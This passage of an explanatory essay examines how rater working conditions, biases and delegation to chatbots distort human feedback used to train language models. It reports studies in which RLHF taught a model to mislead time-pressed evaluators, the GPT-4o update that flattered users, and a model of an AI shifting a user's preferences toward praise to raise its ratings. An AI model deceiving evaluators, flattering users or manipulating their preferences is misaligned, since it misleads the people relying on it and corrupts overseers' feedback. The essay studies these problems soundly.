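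The most detailed study of such instructions, *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), draws on research done between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Miceli and Posada analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. The workers used three online platforms in Venezuela or worked for an outsourcing company in Argentina. Most of the tasks involved labelling images and text, but some were comparisons, such as choosing the better of two lists of search suggestions.

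One set of instructions told workers "We value your individual opinion" and then warned that judges who gave low-quality responses would "be banned and not paid". Clients treated answers that differed from their own as inaccurate, so a worker with an unusual opinion had good reason to guess what the client thought. The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, when the country's minimum wage was worth about a dollar a month. The platforms paid out only once a worker had earned between $5 and $12, so a ban could also cost people money they had already earned. Data workers outside Venezuela are also financially insecure. Futurism cites a study in which about 86 per cent of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year.

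The software also limited workers' answers, usually to a drop-down menu of the client's categories with no way to add another. Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts, told the researchers that his clients wouldn't count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. He had to give the clients' answer if he wanted to be paid. The same recorded label is accurate for a company that wants a model to apply its own policy, but misleading for one that wants to know what Latin American users find hateful.

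Workers also wrote guides for each other in Spanish, with advice on how to avoid a ban. These guides helped people who could barely read the English instructions. But the standard way of fitting a reward model treats each judgement as independent evidence, and a hundred people who follow the same guide provide much less evidence than a hundred people who judge independently.

Miceli and Posada provide strong evidence of what the instructions required and how workers understood them. They did not compare the same tasks done with and without the warnings, so the size of the warnings' effect on the labels is unknown.

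### Length, confidence and flattery

Several experiments have tested which features of an answer sway people. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write in more and less assertive styles. They checked crowdworkers' judgements against more careful ones and found that the crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in assertive answers than in less assertive ones.

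In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its models. They found that whether an answer matched the user's own beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with a reward based only on length, which reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary reward models had brought. However, an AI judge measured that improvement, and AI judges also favour long answers.

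Time pressure matters most in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which people had between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the process described above, people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. The training made the model better at producing answers that people with a few minutes would accept, but no better at the tasks themselves.

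These experiments establish that raters have biases and that a model can learn to exploit them, but not that the rating job causes the biases. People with plenty of time and no supervisor may also like being agreed with and be impressed by confidence. Only the part of a bias that disappears when raters have more time or less to fear is a recording effect.

### Experts who write the marking scheme

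Developers have responded to these weaknesses by hiring experts and asking them to do more than choose between responses. In reporting for The Verge, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), Josh Dzieza explains that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough, except in programming, where a computer can run code and check whether it works. To create similar tests for other fields, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes a piece of work good.

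A freelance writer whom Dzieza calls Katya worked for Mercor, a company that sells training data. She and several hundred others each wrote a question that a user might ask, then an ideal answer, then a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria that an answer had to meet. Each task took hours, and other workers checked the result.

In an invented example, a lawyer writes a rubric for a question about ending a lease, with three points for the right notice period, two for citing the clause and one for staying under 200 words. Unlike a choice between two answers, the rubric records the lawyer's reasons, and a long, confident answer with the wrong notice period can score at most two. But an answer can earn all six points and miss that the clause is unlawful. The lawyer would notice the problem when reading the answer but did not think to list it. Training on the rubric therefore does not reward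 a model for checking whether the clause is lawful.

Experts write their own categories, whereas the Venezuelan workers had to accept the client's, but their working conditions are otherwise quite similar. Katya had to install monitoring software. Managers did not tell her whose AI she was training or what the work was for, and they cancelled the project within days. Secrecy about the purpose makes the data worse as well as the job, because a lawyer would write different rubrics for a chatbot for tenants and a chatbot for a law firm.

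Pay can reach $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), but it can also stop without warning. In *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes taking 20 contracts with five platforms in eight months. An extract in Longreads (2026) describes her typing rubrics and queuing on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer, until the project suddenly vanished. Workers also have to satisfy each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics", as Dzieza puts it in a passage quoted by Longreads. These conditions give experts an incentive to write rubrics that a reviewer will approve quickly, but whether they sacrifice quality to do so is untested.

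### Raters who ask a language model

Raters under pressure can also delegate their judgements to language models. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used these models to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34 per cent of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), which cites both figures, reports a survey of 155 researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed it. These are shares of researchers, so they don't measure how many workers use AI. Nine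 of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in the survey itself.

Some of this text is used to train machine-learning models. Thirty-eight of the 100 had collected text for that purpose. Among the 44 who had noticed AI use, more than half excluded the suspect answers, but six kept at least some of them without special treatment.

Delegation should be even harder to detect in ratings. The researchers' most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers, but a click on A or B contains no writing, and people in a hurry also answer fast. If a rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and clicks on its choice, the developer records the chatbot's preference as a human one. Xia and colleagues list biases that earlier work found in AI judges, which tend to favour longer answers, the answer shown first and answers from similar models. A reward model trained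 on delegated ratings could learn all of these biases, and repeated training on such judgements may add to the risk of model collapse.

### Workers who hide how much they rely on AI

Following an AI's advice can be the right choice, but people sometimes avoid it because of how it looks. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired American freelancers on Upwork for an image-labelling job and analysed data from 449 of them. The freelancers sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". They then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time and could switch if it differed from their answer.

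A personnel specialist would score the workers, and good scores improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how many of each worker's final answers were correct and, for a random two-thirds of workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be in the same job next time.

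| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Correct first answers | 55% | 56% (difference could be chance) |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers thus gave up accuracy, which the specialist could see and had promised to reward, to look less dependent on the AI. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these answers did not clearly improve, and workers did not get better at spotting bad advice. Half of the workers whose switching was visible also learned that the specialist had received assurances about their good record, but this made no difference.

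The workers were right to expect disapproval, at least from people like themselves. Almog later paid some of them to score other workers' profiles, with a bonus that depended on the accuracy of the person they were matched with. They added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of switching.

Almog's mathematical model shows how strong that penalty is. In it, κ is the probability that the AI is right and p is the worker's confidence in their own answer. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever p is below κ. If each switch carries a penalty equivalent to losing λ correct answers, the worker switches only when p is below κ − λ. With the figures above, κ − λ is 0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49, so someone who expected this penalty would keep an answer they were 50 per cent sure of and reject advice that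 was right 85 per cent of the time.

More switching to the AI's answer would make training labels more accurate but less independent. A label copied from the AI adds little to what the developer could get by running the AI alone. Almog's task avoided this tradeoff by recording people's first answers before they saw the AI's recommendation. A developer could use the final answer as the label and the first answer to find the AI's mistakes. Almog studied the change in behaviour and the recorded labels, but did not train a model on those labels.

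### When employers count AI use

Some employers want to see more AI use. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff that performance reviews would include questions about their use of AI. In Almog's model, a reward for switching to the AI's answer raises the threshold above κ. If the AI's advice is right 85 per cent of the time and each switch earns a worker the equivalent of a tenth of a correct answer, the threshold becomes 0.95. A worker who is 90 per cent sure of their own answer then drops it for the AI's. In the model, rewarding reliance on AI and penalising it both lower accuracy.

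The experiment tested only the penalty, so the predicted effect of a reward is untested. Almog's workers might also have behaved differently in a company where everyone used AI openly. But counting AI use encourages people to game the count, for example by running an assistant on a task that doesn't need one. This gaming would also affect any tool that learns from what people accept. If a programmer accepts a suggestion just to raise their usage figure and deletes it a minute later, the tool's developer may record the acceptance as approval.

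### Accepted code and a flattering chatbot

Coding tools do learn from acceptances. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the tab key. In September 2025 the company described how it trains this feature on users' responses. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

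0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should stay silent unless that chance is above 25 per cent. The company reported that its new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

This is a complete feedback loop. The company said it needed about two hours to release a version of the model and collect the data for the next training step. The loop seems to have made the tool less intrusive, but an acceptance shows only that the code looked useful at that moment. GitHub, which makes the rival tool Copilot, warned in 2025 that training for acceptance alone could favour short, simple suggestions, and said it also measured how much accepted text stayed in the code. Neither company's figures show whether programmers changed how they write code because a model was learning from them.

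On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

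The small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released it. The episode is good evidence that user judgements can make a deployed model worse, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the users' clicks contributed.

The users had no time limit, and nobody threatened to reject their clicks. They probably enjoyed the flattering answers. The distortion arises because a thumbs-up button records what pleased them in one conversation but misses what they wanted from an adviser over months.

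### Misreported and changed preferences

A user who clicks on praise may have come to prefer it, in which case the click is accurate. Or they may still want criticism, and the click misreports their preference, as when a hurried rater picks an answer they would reject on a second reading. A developer could test for this by asking again without the pressure. A hurried rater who then picks a different answer had misreported their preference. Someone who still picks praise may have changed or may always have liked it, so the developer also needs a record of their preferences from before they used the chatbot.

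*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, models changing preferences mathematically. The usual framework has a single reward function, R(s, a, s′), which gives the value of an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ represents what the person currently wants. The AI's actions can change θ, and the same action can be good under one θ and bad under another.

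Suppose a user asks a chatbot about business plans in 40 conversations. At first, the user values criticism at 1 and praise at −1. After ten conversations of praise, the user values praise at 2 and criticism at −1. If the chatbot always criticises, the user keeps the original preferences.

| Total value, judged by | Always criticise | Always praise |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original preferences | 40 | −40 |
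| The user's preferences at the time of each conversation | 40 | 50 |
| The preferences of a user who has come to like praise | −40 | 80 |

A system trained to maximise its total rating over all 40 conversations would choose praise, because it would lose ten points while it changed the user and gain 60 afterwards. Every rating would be sincere, so better rating conditions would not help. Carroll and colleagues show that existing training methods can create an incentive for this kind of questionable influence.

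They also examined a cautious rule that lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing is worth zero in the table. Criticism scores below zero under the changed preferences and praise does under the original ones, so the chatbot would have to stay silent. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that such a rule would often recommend inaction in real situations. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should limit that influence rather than try to rule it out.

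One limit that Kanwal and Tran propose is that people should endorse what happened when they look back on it. But the test is the person's final preferences, so the user who has come to like praise would endorse it. Their other limits, such as one against manipulation, would have to rule out this case. The proposal is a sketch, and they leave open how to measure preferences well enough to enforce any of these limits.

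Their review of psychology raises a more basic doubt about whether raters always have an earlier preference that the comparison could distort. People rank the same options differently depending on whether they have to choose between them, rate them or put a price on them, and they often like an option more after choosing it. A rater with no settled view about two chatbot answers may therefore form one because somebody asked. This doubt applies best to matters of taste, since in the medicine example answer B is wrong however the developer asks the question.

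### Written rules and AI judges

Guidelines can make raters repeat a client's opinion, but they can also correct mistakes people make without them. A Tasksource worker told Miceli and Posada that she had to label police cars separately because a self-driving car that treated one as an ordinary car could cause an accident. A manager in Bulgaria said poor labels came more often from different interpretations of the task than from laziness.

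Suppose the medicine raters were told to check the facts first and ignore length, and were given enough time to do so. If this raised the hurried group's rate from 20 to 60 per cent, the pooled rate would rise from 50 to 66 per cent and the reward gap from zero to 0.66. The raters' choices would be further from those they make unaided, but closer to what a patient needs. A rule can help in this way only if its author anticipated the problem. The instructions for one driving project had categories for pedestrians but none for people lying on benches until the client added one.

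Google DeepMind has adopted rules for rating work. According to Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*, researchers can use pilots to test whether instructions are clear and how long a task takes. DeepMind prohibits mass rejections without a reason and pays workers for their time unless there is clear evidence of fraud. These rules should make raters less hurried and less afraid of having their work rejected. A developer could measure the benefit by having two groups rate the same answers, one paid for its time and the other only for accepted work.

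AI judges cost much less than human raters, and time pressure and pay don't affect their ratings. In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using a list of written principles. Anthropic used these comparisons to train for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches models the text of the company's safety rules and uses an AI judge that has access to those rules. Xia and colleagues write that developers increasingly replace or supplement human ratings with AI ones, but they don't report the share at each company, so it is unclear how much leading labs still depend on human raters.

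Replacing raters with an AI judge removes the recording effect on their judgements but leaves the judge's own biases. Xia and colleagues correct these with a smaller set of human ratings. Suppose an AI judge picks the long, wrong answer in 60 per cent of 10,000 comparisons. On another 500 similar comparisons, the judge again picks it in 60 per cent, but careful human raters pick it in 30 per cent. Adding the 500 human ratings to the judge's 10,000 would lower the overall rate only to 58.6 per cent. Their method instead uses the 500 comparisons to estimate the judge's bias, which is 30 percentage points, and subtracts it from the judge's rate on the 10,000, which gives 30 per cent. The full method also adjusts for differences between the two sets of answers. In experiments on writing with a given sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, its results came close to those of training on human ratings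 alone.

The correction assumes that the human ratings are right. If 40 per cent of the people who rate those 500 comparisons are hurried, the raters as a group pick B half the time, and the method adjusts all 10,000 of the AI's ratings to match. The reward gap is then zero, as it was when people did all the rating.
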